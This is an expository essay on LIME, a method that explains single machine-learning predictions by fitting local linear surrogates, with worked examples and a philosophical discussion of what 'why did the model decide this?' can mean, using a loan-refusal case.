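# LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and whether local surrogate explanations can reveal why a model decides

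## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a small linear formula to the results. The formula's weights serve as the explanation. A large positive weight on a word, for example, means that the output tended to be higher for copies that kept the word. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it has become a standard tool of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models intelligible to people. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

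People disagree about whether LIME's weights give the model's reasons for an output or describe how the output varies with the input, leaving open how the model arrived at it. It is hard to judge which view is right without knowing exactly what LIME calculates, which can be worked out by hand in a small case.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, usually by giving each class a probability. For example, a spam filter might take an email and output 0.97 for "spam". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The result can be a neural network with millions of these numbers, or a random forest, which averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. A person who examined the internals of either one would have a hard time finding out why this email got 0.97. LIME treats every model as a black box, even one whose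 internals are readable, and studies only its inputs and outputs. It is called "model-agnostic" because the same procedure works on a neural network, a random forest, or any other classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to act on a single prediction and whether to use a model at all, and they tested LIME on both decisions in experiments with simulated and human users. Their opening example is a model that predicts flu for a patient. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with her medical knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that give a "qualitative understanding" of how the components of the input relate to the prediction. This definition covers only inputs and outputs, not how the model gets from one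 to the other. Yet the abstract also refers to understanding "the reasons behind predictions", and it is not obvious that relating inputs to outputs provides that understanding.

### Surrogates, global and local

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, give the example of a logistic regression, a formula with one readable coefficient per input variable, standing in for a neural network. The idea predates LIME, and Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, trace it to Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996.

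A global surrogate has to imitate the model on every input, but a formula short enough to read will rarely match a complex model everywhere. LIME's surrogate is local, so it only has to imitate the model near the one input the user wants explained. A curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch, and a linear formula may likewise do well near that input even if it fails badly further away. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the three inventors for a wider readership, explains that the highlighted symptoms in the flu case may approximate the model faithfully for patients who resemble this one, but probably do not represent how it behaves for all patients.

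A good surrogate has high local fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the model's outputs near the input being explained. This does not guarantee that it matches the model on inputs farther away. A symptom that strongly affects the prediction for one patient may hardly matter across the hospital, and the reverse can also happen.

### The algorithm

LIME begins by splitting the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the superpixels (patches of adjacent, similar pixels) in an image. This list of parts is called the interpretable representation. The model may instead take a text as word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, or an image as three colour values for every pixel, and neither form is useful to a reader. The input in the model's form is $x$, a list of $d$ numbers. The interpretable representation is $x'$,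 a string of $d'$ ones and zeros in which 1 means that a part is present. For a text or an image, $x'$ starts out as all ones.

LIME next makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the input. It randomly turns some of the ones in $x'$ into zeros, which yields a new string $z'$, and then builds the text or image $z$ that corresponds to it. Ribeiro's April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, uses the sentence "I hate this movie", whose copies include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". In the 2016 paper, the program first draws the number of parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draws the parts. For images, Knab and colleagues instead describe switching each patch on or off independently. With 20 parts, independent switching at even odds keeps 18 or more of them in about 2 copies out of 10,000, compared with about 15 out of 100 when the number is drawn first.

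The program then runs the model on every copy to get the output $f(z)$, which for a classifier is the probability of one chosen class. If the user asks about several classes, LIME explains each one separately, so a photograph can get one set of weights for "tree frog" and another for "pool table". LIME also works with models that take embeddings as input, because the program can convert the shortened sentence to embeddings before running the model and still attach the weights to words.

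These queries take up most of LIME's running time, which grows with the number of copies, $N$, and the time the model takes per copy, but not with the size of the training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees with $N = 5000$, and around 10 minutes per image for Inception, an image network from Google.

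Some copies keep nearly the whole input and others keep almost nothing. LIME gives the close ones more influence on the fit, through the weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original and the copy. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance. In the standard software, as Knab and colleagues describe it, $D$ is the straight-line distance between the strings of ones and zeros, so a copy with $m$ parts switched off lies at distance $\sqrt{m}$. If $\sigma = 3$, a copy that lacks 4 parts has weight $e^{-4/9}$, about 0.64, and one that lacks 16 has about 0.17. If $\sigma = 1$, the same two copies get about 0.018 and one ten-millionth, so the second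 has almost no effect on the explanation.

The formula does not fix $\sigma$. Gruber and Kopper remark that nobody can say in advance how to specify a neighbourhood properly, and the choice can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, for LIME, the rule that generates the perturbations determines which neighbourhood counts as local. What "local" means therefore depends on settings that the user picks or, more often, leaves at the default.

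The program now has a table of $N$ rows, each with a string $z'$, an output $f(z)$ and a weight $\pi_x(z)$. Call this table $\mathcal{Z}$. To it LIME fits a linear surrogate $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, where $w_g$ is a list of weights, one for each part. The dot stands for multiplying each weight by the matching 1 or 0 and adding up, so the surrogate's output is just the sum of the weights of the parts that are present. The misfit between surrogate and model is the weighted squared error

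$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{(z,z')\in\mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

A surrogate with 300 weights might have a small error and still be unreadable, so the full objective adds a term for complexity:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $G$ is the family of possible surrogates, $\Omega(g)$ measures the complexity of a surrogate $g$, and the explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate with the lowest total. Ribeiro and colleagues state this for any readable family. If $G$ contains decision trees, $\Omega$ can be the depth of the tree. For their linear surrogates, they impose a hard limit by setting $\Omega(g)$ to zero if at most $K$ weights are nonzero, and to infinity otherwise. The choice of $K$ depends on how much the reader can handle, so a limit of six words means $K = 6$.

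Finding the best $K$ parts exactly would mean comparing every possible selection, and a text of 50 different words has almost 16 million selections of six. LIME uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. The program starts with a penalty large enough to make every weight zero, then gradually reduces it. Parts enter the formula one after another, and the program stops when it has $K$ of them. Lasso also shrinks the weights that are not zero, so the program recomputes the weights of the chosen parts by least squares, which minimises the squared error with no penalty.

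LIME produces an attribution, a number for each chosen part of the input that is meant to express how much that part contributed to the model's output. In an example from Ribeiro's blog post, a random forest sorts newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity" and gives one message a probability of 0.57 for atheism. LIME assigns 0.14 to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". If both words are removed, the surrogate predicts $0.57 - 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.31$, and Ribeiro reports that the forest's own output was close to that. The weights are therefore predictions about how edits change the output, and anyone with access to the model can check them by making the edits.

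### Text, images and tables

For text, LIME needs a rule for what counts as one part. According to the documentation of the *lime package*, the official Python software, all occurrences of a word count as one part by default, so switching the word off removes them all. Users can instead treat each position separately, with a placeholder in the gap, but the documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order in some way.

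For an image, LIME first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide it into patches called superpixels. In the O'Reilly article's tree-frog example, the program then greys out random patches, queries the model for the probability of a tree frog, fits the weighted linear model, and displays the patches with the highest positive weights while greying out everything else. A "missing" patch is always replaced with something. Grey is conventional, but other replacements are possible, such as the mean pixel intensity, which Knab and colleagues mention.

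Tables are awkward for LIME because a row of data has no absent parts. Every patient has some age and some blood pressure. LIME therefore divides each numerical column into bins and treats membership of a bin as the part. The Python package uses quartiles by default, each holding a quarter of the training data, and R Documentation's *lime*, the manual for the corresponding R package, also lists four quantile bins as the default. Sokol and colleagues describe how the program then perturbs a row. It draws a bin for each numerical column and a category for each categorical one. Before querying the model, it turns each bin back into a number by sampling from a bell curve fitted to that bin and cut off at the edges, which adds further randomness. Finally, it recodes each column of the perturbed row as 1 if the value falls in the same bin as in the original row, and 0 otherwise.

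This recoding changes what a weight means. Suppose a column $x_1$ has the bins "below 2", "2 to 7" and "above 7", and the row to explain has the value 4. As Sokol and colleagues stress, the weight on $x_1$ compares being between 2 and 7 with being outside that range, which lumps "below 2" and "above 7" together. If the model's output is higher at low values and lower at high ones, the two effects can cancel and the weight can come out near zero, even though the column matters a great deal. A positive weight also doesn't mean that a higher value would raise the output. The recoding does help to make an explanation of tabular data local. A perturbed row may lie almost anywhere in the range of the training data, but the kernel and the coding of whether each value shares a bin with the row being explained tie the fit to that row.

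The software departs from the published algorithm in a few other ways. The package fits an intercept, which is the surrogate's output when every part is off, whereas the paper's formula $w_g \cdot z'$ has no constant term. By default, the package computes the final weights with ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero by penalising their squares, whereas the paper uses plain least squares. It also picks the $K$ parts differently. When the user asks for six or fewer, it adds parts one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit at each step. For longer explanations, it fits all parts together and keeps those with the largest weights. Lasso is available as an option. The package makes 5,000 copies for a text or a table row and 1,000 for an image by default. Most people who say they used LIME used some version of these defaults, so statements about "LIME" in the literature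 are often about the package.

### "Not good", by hand

Suppose a sentiment model outputs the probability that a text is positive, and its input is the two-word review "not good". Keeping or removing each word gives only four possible copies, so LIME doesn't need to sample them. (A text of 20 different words has over a million.) The model outputs 0.10 for "not good", 0.30 for "not" alone, 0.90 for "good" alone and 0.50 for the empty text. In this example, all four copies count equally and the explanation keeps both words, so $K = 2$.

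Because every combination occurs once and with the same weight, the least-squares weight of a word is simply the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not", that is $(0.10 + 0.30)/2 - (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.20 - 0.70 = -0.50$. For "good", it is $(0.10 + 0.90)/2 - (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.50 - 0.40 = +0.10$. The intercept follows from the requirement that the surrogate be right on average. The mean output is 0.45 and each word is present in half the copies, so the intercept is $0.45 + 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.65$. The surrogate is therefore

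$$g = 0.65 - 0.50\,[\text{not}] + 0.10\,[\text{good}],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not.

| Copy | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| empty text | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

The 0.65 is the surrogate's estimate for a text with neither word. The model's real output there is 0.50.

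The −0.50 is an average of two different effects. Adding "not" to the empty text lowers the output by 0.20, and adding it to "good" lowers it by 0.80. But both effects are negative, so a reader can correctly conclude that "not" pulls this model towards "negative".

The weight for "good" is more misleading. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the output by 0.40, and adding it to "not" lowers the output by 0.20, so the average effect is +0.10. But the review that LIME is supposed to explain contains "not", and deleting "good" from it raises the probability of "positive" from 0.10 to 0.30. The explanation therefore credits "good" with a small positive contribution, even though the word lowers the output for this review. The +0.10 is a correct average over four texts, only one of which is the review.

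A formula that gives each word a fixed amount cannot represent how "good" has one effect alone and another after "not". Reproducing the model exactly would require a further term for the pair: $0.50 - 0.20\,[\text{not}] + 0.40\,[\text{good}] - 0.60\,[\text{not and good}]$. LIME's linear family omits that last term, so the fit spreads its effect over the remaining terms, which causes the four errors of 0.15. Unequal kernel weights would spread it differently.

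The same example shows how much the surrogate depends on the details of the fit. With $K = 1$, the surrogate keeps only "not" and becomes $0.70 - 0.50\,[\text{not}]$. It predicts 0.20 for the review, which is closer to the true 0.10 than the two-word version's prediction, though its total squared error is slightly larger (0.10 against 0.09). The paper's formula, taken literally, has no intercept. Leaving it out forces the surrogate to output zero for the empty text, which makes the fit much worse: the weights change to about −0.07 for "not" and +0.53 for "good", and the prediction for the review becomes 0.47. Ridge regression has little effect when there are many samples. A penalty of strength 1 would halve both weights with only these four copies, but would move them by less than a thousandth with 5,000 equally weighted copies spread evenly over the four combinations.

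SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a related method that also adds up one number per part, but its regression form weights the copies so that the fit returns Shapley values, as Sarpong and Commey note. These values come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For "not good", SHAP would give the same −0.50 and +0.10, but it would start from 0.50, the model's actual output for the empty text, so its numbers would add up to exactly 0.10.

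### Two limits that the inventors concede

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretable representation may be unable to express the cause of an output. Their example is a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out some patches of the photograph leaves the others sepia, so no pattern of present and absent patches isolates the tone. LIME will still assign weights to the patches and highlight some of them. Similarly, a text classifier might respond to the order of two words, which a list of word weights cannot represent, even with a separate weight for each position. A better fit would not help, because the explanation can only use features that the representation includes.

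They also concede that a model may be strongly non-linear even close to the input, in which case there may be no faithful linear explanation. "Not good" is a small example. They propose measuring the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user. The Python package does this by returning $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For "not good", $R^2$ is $1 - 0.09/0.35$, or 0.74. Many users would accept that fit without checking further, even though the surrogate gives "good" the wrong sign.

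The general objective also allows other families of surrogates. A decision tree that checks first for "not" and then for "good" has four end points, one for each copy, and would match the invented model perfectly. Sokol and colleagues compared linear and tree surrogates on a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents, with a random forest as the black box and a point they chose for its complicated surroundings. The linear surrogate put part of one crescent in the wrong class, while the tree followed the boundary well and gave them the rule that the class is blue if the first coordinate is at most 0.265 or the second exceeds 0.609. Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of family for later work because linear explanations did quite well in their own experiments.

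### From one prediction to the whole model

Explaining one output gives little guidance on whether to trust a model in general, and nobody will read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore devised submodular pick, which selects a few explained cases to represent the model. The user chooses the number of cases, $B$. The program explains a large set of inputs and puts the absolute weights in a table $W$, with one row per input and one column per part of the input, such as a word. It scores each word $j$ by the square root of its column total, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so words that appear in many explanations count for more. The value of a selection is the sum of the scores of all words that appear in at least one of its explanations. A second explanation with the same words adds nothing, so varied selections score higher. Finding the best selection is computationally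 hard, so the program builds one greedily, each time adding the case that contributes the most new value. The value is submodular, meaning that a case adds less the more the selection already covers, and this guarantees that the greedy result reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. The Python package draws 1,000 inputs by default and returns five explanations. The method is harder to apply to images, because the seventh patch of one photograph does not correspond to the seventh patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by features such as colour histograms but do not develop the idea. Submodular pick also does not check whether the local fits are accurate, so a word with a misleading weight in many explanations gets a high score, and the program favours cases that include it.

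## What the question "why did the model decide this?" can ask for

LIME's weights describe how a model's output tends to change when parts of the input are added or removed. Whether that answers "why did the model decide this?" depends partly on what the person asking wants to know.

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a model whose inputs are the applicant's yearly income, existing debt, date of birth and home address. One applicant earns €30,000 and owes €15,000, and the model outputs "refuse". Suppose also that someone has run the model on every possible application and found that it outputs "refuse" whenever the debt exceeds 40 per cent of the income, and "approve" otherwise. Real credit models are more complicated, and LIME never provides a complete description like this one. The description is the model's complete input-output function, which pairs every input with its output,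 and it fully answers the question "what does the model compute?"

The applicant can accept all of this and still ask why the model refused her. She might want to know which of her details made the difference, or what steps the program took to reach its output. She might also be asking what the calculation is for, how training produced a model like this one, or whether the refusal was right.

### Which inputs the refusal depended on

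The applicant can work out from the pattern what would have changed her result. On her income, she would have got the loan if her debt had been €12,000 or less. With her debt, she would have needed an income of at least €37,500. Her date of birth and address make no difference.

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on facts of this kind. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory holds that X causes Y if and only if the value of Y would change under some intervention on X. An intervention changes X while holding other variables constant. A good explanation then lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The reviewer contrasts this with the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view, using the example of a patient who recovers after taking a drug. Salmon would require an account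 of the drug's chemical interactions in the body. Woodward would require only that the patient would probably not have recovered without the drug, which a controlled trial can establish while the chemistry remains unknown. By Woodward's standard, the loan refusal can be explained without mentioning the program's internals. Defenders of LIME can build on this theory, because LIME's perturbations are interventions on the model's input.

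The reviewer objects that the theory defines causation through intervention, which is itself a causal concept. He thinks this is harmless if the theory is about how to test causal claims, but viciously circular if it is about what those claims mean. The objection matters little for the bank's model, since intervening on its input just means typing in a different number.

A more practical difficulty is that earning more can change other entries on the form besides income. If the applicant takes a second job and borrows money for a car to get there, her debt rises along with her income, and the model may refuse her again. Querying the model can show how its decision changes when the entries change, but not how her income and debt affect each other. She needs to know both to work out what she should do differently next time.

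Some true statements about dependence also explain very little. Hitchcock and Woodward accept "the car accelerated because Mary depressed the gas pedal" as an explanation but call explanations like it shallow. "The model refused you because of your debt" is about as informative. Woodward (1997) emphasizes tracing patterns of dependence, and by that measure the 40 per cent pattern explains more than any single fact within it.

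### Compared with what?

Even with the whole pattern available, it is unclear whether the applicant's income or her debt explains the refusal. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and points out that the same words can express different questions in different contexts. The context often supplies the alternatives the asker has in mind, which philosophers call the contrast class.

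The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrates this with a famine in India. A peasant attributes it to the drought, while a World Health Organization official attributes it to the government's failure to store food. Both can be right, because the drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why it struck India and not other countries. Lipton calls the alternative in each comparison the foil. He argues that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause that has no counterpart in the foil.

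The loan applicant's neighbour also owes €15,000 but earns €40,000, and the bank approved his loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not him, the answer is her income. Her sister earns €30,000, owes €5,000 and also got a loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her sister, the answer is her debt. Both answers are correct, even though the questions are about the same applicant, model and refusal.

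The question is harder to answer when she is compared with a colleague who earns €45,000 and owes €9,000. She would have got the loan with either his income or his debt. Lipton acknowledges that his account needs a rule for cases with several differences but does not provide one.

LIME compares the input with a foil that users seldom choose. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that switching a feature off to measure its contribution leaves open "the contribution compared to what?" The loan applicant's salary can't be left out of a table row, so the program has to substitute another, and it is unclear which. Replacing her €30,000 with €35,000 doesn't change the output, because 40 per cent of €35,000 is €14,000 and she owes more than that. Replacing it with €40,000 changes the output to "approve". Whether her income affects the decision therefore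 depends on the salary used for comparison.

### By what steps the program produced it

One program could divide the debt by the income and check whether the result exceeds 0.4. Another could multiply the income by 0.4 and check whether the debt exceeds the product. Both give the same output for every applicant who has an income, so we can't tell from the input-output function which one the bank runs. Critics of LIME emphasize this difference between a model's outputs and the steps that produce them.

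The vision scientist David Marr (1982) placed what a device does and how it does it at different levels of analysis. His example is a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he calls the computational theory, covers what the device does, in this case addition, and why. The second level covers how the device represents numbers and which algorithm it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The third level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register with very different hardware. Marr stresses that the levels are only loosely connected, so knowing one leaves a wide choice at the others.

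The applicant may not care whether the program divides or multiplies, since she needs the same income either way. An engineer has more reason to care, because if the bank starts taking applications from people with no income, the program that divides will stop with an error, while the one that multiplies will refuse anyone who has a debt. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the outputs for applicants with an income.

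### What the calculation is for

Marr uses "why" to mean why a computation suits its task, not how its steps are carried out, and he pairs it with "what" at his top level of analysis. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its cost. Marr notes that these conditions mathematically define addition.

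A similar argument works for the loan model. The decision should not depend on which currency the bank uses, so multiplying income and debt by the same number should not change the decision. A larger debt should also never turn a refusal into an approval. A rule based on income and debt that meets both conditions must be a cut-off on the ratio of debt to income. This explains why a ratio suits the bank's purpose better than, say, the difference between income and debt, but not why the cut-off is at 40 per cent.

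Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that answering Marr's "why" requires looking beyond the mechanism to its environment. One of their examples is a network in the brainstem that converts signals about the speed of an eye movement into signals about the eye's position. The network performs integration, which suits the task because the distance a real eye travels is the integral of its speed over time. The calculation therefore mirrors a relation in the world. Bechtel and Shagrir report that many other readers of Marr give the top level a smaller role. Some think it only states the phenomenon to be explained, and that the explanation comes from the levels below.

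The input-output function does not reveal the purpose, because a bank could use the 40 per cent cut-off either to reduce defaults or to keep out young families with large debts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), separates two meanings of "why". "How come?" asks what process led to something, and "what for?" asks what purpose it serves.

In a story by van Fraassen, a guest on a terrace complains about the long shadow of a tower. His host explains that he built the tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and that the sun and the laws of geometry determine the shadow. That evening, a maid tells the guest that the host had murdered a woman he loved and made the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. The host uses the tower's height to explain the shadow,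 while the maid uses the intended shadow to explain the height. Measuring the tower and the shadow would not settle which version is true, because the measurements fit both.

### How training made the model this way

The 40 per cent cut-off comes from the model's training data, the bank's records of past borrowers, in which defaults became common above that ratio. Suppose the records come from a recession, when many people with debts lost their jobs. Records from better years might have produced a cut-off of 55 per cent, and this applicant, at 50 per cent, would have got her loan.

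This is a "how come?" question, like the question about steps, but it concerns how the model was trained. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, warns against confusing the program that a trained system runs with the learning algorithm that developed it. A complete record of the steps from this applicant's details to "refuse" would not include the recession. Testing whether the recession mattered would require changing the training data, retraining the model and comparing the two versions, which LIME does not do because it queries only the finished model.

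A model can also learn a rule that does not serve its intended purpose. Zednik repeats a well-known story, which he considers probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from sunny days and all those of enemy tanks from cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead.

### Whether the refusal was justified

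A rejected loan applicant who asks "why?" is often asking the bank to defend its decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the computer scientists Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown, who distinguish an explanation, which answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?", from a justification, which answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" A loan decision also raises the question of whether it is fair or lawful to refuse people on these grounds, even if the prediction is accurate.

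Suppose the applicant's €15,000 debt is a student loan with no repayments due until she earns more. She can then afford the new loan, so the refusal was a mistake, but it is still true that the model refused her because of her debt. A prediction can also be right for an indefensible reason. A model that refused people because of their surnames would sometimes refuse someone who was certain to default.

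The applicant still needs to know what the refusal depended on, because she can hardly contest it otherwise. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever gives the explanation also selects it, and can attribute a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that is a proxy for one the law protects. The applicant may then drop a complaint she should have pursued.

### Different people need different answers

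Pluralism is the view that no single one of these questions is the real one, and Zednik gives a detailed version of it for AI. He starts with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". For Zednik, an element can be a step in a calculation or a state of the system, and it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain an output. On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a person, and the opacity is removed when that person gains the knowledge they lack.

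Zednik supports this with a comparison to human behaviour. People explain each other's actions by brain processes, by computations, and by beliefs and desires. He considers these explanations equally legitimate and what they refer to equally real, but their usefulness depends on who is asking. A full list of a neural network's internal numbers would leave the loan applicant as puzzled as before. It might not help the developers much either, because the numbers interact in complicated ways and the network may have learned categories that correspond to no single number. If only such a list counted as a true explanation, almost nobody would have an explanation they could understand.

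He then adapts Marr's levels into four questions and assigns them to the people involved with a system, with a loan model as his example. The answer to "what" is the function from inputs to outputs. The answer to "why" is how that function corresponds to regularities in the world, as in Marr. The answer to "how" is the internal states and transitions between input and output, and the answer to "where" is the hardware that carries them out.

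| Person | Main question for Zednik | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Teller who enters the data | What | The format for a date of birth, and which output to pass on |
| Employee who makes the decision | Why | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high financial risk |
| Applicant | Why | That a low income contributed to the refusal |
| Past borrower in the training data | Why | Which personal information the system represents |
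| Developer | How and where | The learned categories that lead to an output |
| Examiner, such as a regulator | Why | Whether the model links foreign birth to high risk |

According to Zednik, people with "what" and "why" questions can look at the environment and need not look inside the system, but developers must. For instance, a loan model might combine several details into a category that roughly matches "foolhardy", and finding that category would help a developer who wants to change the model's behaviour.

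Zednik cautiously treats LIME as a way to answer "what" and "why" questions. For these questions he mainly recommends heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an input most responsible for the output. Heatmaps stop being useful when people can't recognise what the highlighted parts show. LIME's linear formula may then help, he writes, though such approximations always risk "over-simplification and misrepresentation". He does not credit LIME with answering "how" or "where" questions, which he thinks require looking inside the model.

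Marr's "why" is also narrower than the everyday word. LIME approximates the function from inputs to outputs, which addresses only his "what". Answering his "why" also requires a fact about the world, such as that people with large debts relative to their income default more often. LIME doesn't provide such facts because it doesn't compare the model's outputs with what borrowers later did.

### The right question and the wrong answer

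Many disputes about LIME can be settled by pluralism, the view that "why did the model decide this?" can ask for different things. An engineer who complains that LIME leaves out the steps of the model's computation need not disagree with an applicant who is glad to learn that her debt mattered, because they are asking different questions. But an explanation that addresses the right question can still be false.

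Suppose LIME sorts incomes into ranges and gives "income between €25,000 and €35,000" a large weight towards refusal. A bank employee reads this and tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €36,000. This is the kind of answer she wanted, since she had asked what her refusal depended on, but it is wrong. The model would still refuse her, because she owes €15,000 and 40 per cent of €36,000 is only €14,400. For Woodward (2000), a relationship is explanatory only if it correctly describes what would happen under the change in question, even if nobody can make that change. The employee's answer fails that condition, regardless of who asked the question.

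Zednik requires people to know the relevant elements, and nobody can know something false, so his framework assumes that answers are true but offers no way to tell whether LIME has produced a true one. People can ask different questions about a decision without the truth of each answer depending on their perspective. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* points out that dependence on context can disappear once someone spells out what the dependence is. For example, "Why did the bank refuse her?" has different answers for different askers, but if the question is "Why did it refuse her and not her sister?", the answer is the same for the applicant, the bank and the regulator.

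The table also divides the questions among people too neatly. Zednik assigns examiners to "why" in his main discussion but to "how" in his conclusion, and an examiner may well need to ask both. Suppose the bank replaces its model with a neural network whose output does depend on the home address. LIME's weights could alert a regulator to that dependence. But the network might also have combined the address with other details into an internal category that mostly picks out people born abroad, and the regulator would need to look inside the network to find out.

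## The case that a local surrogate gives the model's reasons

If deleting a word from an email changes a spam filter's output, the output depended on that word. On Woodward's interventionist view, facts about this kind of dependence explain the output, and LIME gathers thousands of them by altering the input and recording the model's outputs. A defender of LIME can therefore argue that its weights give the model's reasons in an ordinary sense of "reasons". When a doctor asks why a model predicted flu, "because the patient was sneezing" is a good answer if the model would have predicted something else without the sneezing.

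It is easier to establish which features affected a model's decision with LIME than with only a record of the model's past decisions. In a bank's records, for example, older applicants may tend to have higher incomes and smaller debts, which makes it hard to tell whether age, income or debt mattered. For text and images, LIME avoids this problem by making copies of the input and randomly selecting which parts each copy keeps. Drug trials randomly assign patients to treatment for the same reason.

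The comparison with a trial can be made exact. Suppose the program switches each part off independently at even odds, and a copy that lacks $m$ parts gets the kernel weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, as in the earlier examples. This weight is a product with one factor of $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ for each missing part. The weighted copies therefore behave as if the program had kept each part independently with probability

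$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

If the surrogate has an intercept, keeps every part and uses plain least squares, then with enough copies the weight of part $j$ approaches

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[f(z)\mid z'_j=1\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[f(z)\mid z'_j=0\bigr],$$

which is the average output with the part minus the average output without it. A drug trial estimates the same kind of difference between treated and untreated patients.

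The formula also accounts for the misleading weight in the "not good" example, where "good" got +0.10 although it lowered the output for that review. The weight of "good" is $0.4 - 0.6p$, where $p$ is the chance that "not" is present. Counting all copies equally makes $p$ one half and gives +0.10. With $\sigma = 1$, $p$ rises to 0.73 and the weight correctly becomes negative, at −0.04. Any kernel width below about 1.2 gives a negative weight. A defender can therefore blame the error on too wide a neighbourhood and keep the idea of measuring dependence. But a user who sees only the +0.10 has no reason to suspect that the kernel is too wide.

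LIME can also find dependence that a simpler experiment would miss. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative if it contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and 0.1 otherwise. If the review contains both words, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so someone who tested one word at a time would conclude that neither mattered. LIME detects their effect because some of its altered copies of the review lack both words. If the four possible combinations count equally, each word gets a weight of 0.40.

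### Explaining with a model that is false in places

A linear surrogate will be wrong about some inputs whenever the model isn't linear. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" and that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not historically required strict truth. Scientists routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions in a theory or model.

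The ideal gas law is a standard example. It relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating the molecules as tiny elastic spheres that do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, yet the law helps to explain why heating a sealed tin raises the pressure inside. Biologists make even less realistic assumptions when they explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. One model treats the bats as pairs of players in a repeated game and assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would obscure how sharing benefits bats whose neighbours share in return.

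LIME's distortions can serve similar purposes. The surrogate is simple enough to read. It gives every part outside the chosen $K$ a weight of exactly zero, which is rarely true of the model but shows the reader that those parts made little difference. It also leaves out the model's behavior far from the input, which suits a loan applicant who wants to know what a modest rise in income would do.

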